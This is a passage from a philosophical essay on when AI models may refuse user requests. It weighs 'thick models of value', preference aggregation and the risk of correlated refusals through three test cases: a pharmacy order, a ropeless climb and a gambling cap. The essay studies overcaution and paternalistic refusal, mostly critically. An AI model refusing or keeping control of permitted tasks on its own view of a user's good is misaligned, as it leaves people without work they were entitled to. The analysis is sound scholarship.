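An assistant might also do better with a fuller account of what each user cares about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking of preferences leaves out why someone holds them, and that unstructured written rules are inadequate too. An instruction to be helpful, for example, doesn't determine whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

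"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes "thick models of value", which represent values together with their justifications and connections to one another. The paper compares these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say. It argues that a model can likewise specify what a value is like without imposing a single vision of a flourishing life.

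*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, an earlier draft by Edelman (2021), gives one version of this idea, treating values as ways of directing one's attention. A driver watches the road to avoid a crash, and would lose nothing she cares about if a machine did it for her. Someone who values honesty with her friends would not hand that over to a machine, even if she got the same benefits. She sees honesty as part of a good friendship, so Edelman counts it as one of her values.

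We can ask a similar question of the people in the three test cases. Ana would happily stay well without the supplement. Carla would not have a double climb the cliff for her. Ben might say he only wants to win back his rent, in which case he would be just as glad to get the money some other way, or he might say he loves the game. The answers help distinguish means from ends, but they don't show which ends are good. Edelman also says he isn't proposing such interviews at the scale recommender systems would need.

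Edelman and colleagues describe a study in which Klingefjord and colleagues used this idea to set norms for an AI. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond in difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. Some participants started with what the Bible says but, on reflection, focused on whether the girl could consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

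That is encouraging evidence that people can accept a norm they didn't choose. But it comes from one country, and a person who thinks a procedure is fair may still object when an assistant refuses her own request. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is "still mostly theoretical".

Ruan proposes a theory of economic value, not rules for assistants, but part of it is relevant to refusals. Ruan thinks people need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse, leave and change their goals. An AI acting for someone might pursue the goal she gave it while making it harder for her to change that goal. A cap would have this effect if Ben could never remove it, but not if he could remove it by giving a day's notice.

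### Who writes the norms?

Someone has to decide what a good assistant does, and researchers often don't specify whose values they mean. Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 91 per cent did not identify whose values they were using. Only 3 per cent described values in their social context, although the reviewers agreed on that question only about half the time.

Broad agreement on principles may not help much. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Two developers who both want their AI to avoid harm could disagree about whether it should make Carla's booking. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or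 Central Asia.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people haven't agreed on norms, developers could use the norms they would agree on. This requires less negotiation, but someone still has to work out what people would accept. If the developer does that alone, users can't easily tell an imagined agreement from the developer's own opinion.

They also point out that disagreement matters less when an AI has little effect on other people, because people can each use a system whose norms suit them. This works well for Carla, who can choose an assistant that books dangerous climbs while a more cautious climber chooses one that doesn't. It works less well for Ben, who could set a cap with one assistant and switch to another at midnight.

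### When there is nowhere else to go

The comparison with a pharmacist assumes that Ana can go to another pharmacy. Suppose the town has ten pharmacies, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing her. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same AI model to decide, the chance is 30 per cent. So a norm for when to refuse can amount to a ban if every pharmacy follows it.

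A single assistant can have a similar degree of control. If Carla's assistant holds her passwords and handles her payments, switching to another may take her a week, while the good weather may last only three days. What matters is whether she can still act on her choice in time after the assistant declines.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that AI systems used to exercise power over others should meet standards that are legitimate as well as fair. The more an assistant controls access, the harder it is to defend a refusal as simply how assistants behave. If Carla has no other way to make the trip, the refusal needs the same justification as an override. London and Heidari's life-plan condition would then count against the refusal, which removes a plan she values without replacing it.

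Developers can reduce this problem by letting an assistant decline a task without keeping control of it. It could tell Carla that it hasn't booked the train and give her the payment details so she can book it herself. This seems to be the least that would meet Ruan's requirement that people can refuse and leave. An immediate handover would defeat the purpose of Ben's cap, but the assistant could hand over control after a notice period he had agreed to.

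### Do the norms contain a view of the good?

The pharmacist may not be judging what is good for Ana, but whoever wrote the rule she follows probably thought that avoidable illness is bad for people. The bank's rule relies less on a view of what is good for people because it treats casinos and pianos alike. But whoever chose the day's delay may have thought that people do better when they act on settled wishes, and a customer who values spontaneity could disagree.

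The richer models of value have the same difficulty. Edelman and colleagues want their model to distinguish values such as love and responsibility from fads and addictions. The comparison to a grammar makes their proposal sound more neutral than it is, because a grammar doesn't reject a sentence for being shallow. Ruan's theory counts spiritual well-being as part of flourishing. Ruan denies imposing one plan of life, but many people would not accept spiritual well-being as a standard for their own lives.

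A norm can have several justifications, so we can ask whether it would still have a point without any claim about the user's own good. There would still be a reason to refuse to help Carla climb above a crowded path, because she could fall on someone. Ben's notice period would still have a point if he had agreed to it. The pharmacist could still delay Ana's order because her customers count on her to check. But a rule against booking ropeless climbs, made only to protect the climbers, would have no point without the claim that staying safe is better for them. An assistant that followed this rule might not be judging what is good for Carla, but its developer would already have done so.

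### Could preferences justify the norms after all?

A preference theorist might accept role norms and argue that people's preferences justify them. Ana may want her order filled tonight, but she would probably rather live in a town where pharmacists check for drug interactions. Her preference for that policy could justify delaying her order.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They say the copyright veto could simply be a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. They also distinguish a procedure for making decisions from the standard for whether a decision is right. A preference theorist could say that assistants should follow norms because that procedure best satisfies people's preferences overall.

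This is a plausible account of many norms, including the bank's notice period. It is less convincing when people have preferences about how others live. Suppose 60 people in Carla's town each have a preference of strength 1 that assistants refuse to help with ropeless climbs, Carla has a preference of strength 50 to climb, and nobody else cares. If we add up the preferences, the total favours refusal by 60 to 50. In a town half the size, it would favour Carla by 50 to 30. It seems wrong for her freedom to depend on how many neighbours she has.

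The theorist could exclude preferences about other people's private lives, and say that people would prefer this rule on reflection. He then has to explain what counts as good reflection, and why a neighbour's preference should be excluded if she reflects carefully and still wants to ban someone's private conduct.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also question whether the preference comes before the reason. A rater prefers a harmless answer because she thinks it is harmless, so her preference depends on her reason. The theorist might reply that avoiding harm matters to her only because she cares about it. That dispute is hard to settle, but even if he is right, the preferences he needs for his argument are about how assistants should treat everyone. People express those preferences when they vote, argue or rate answers, and an assistant would not find them in a record of the trips Carla has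 booked.
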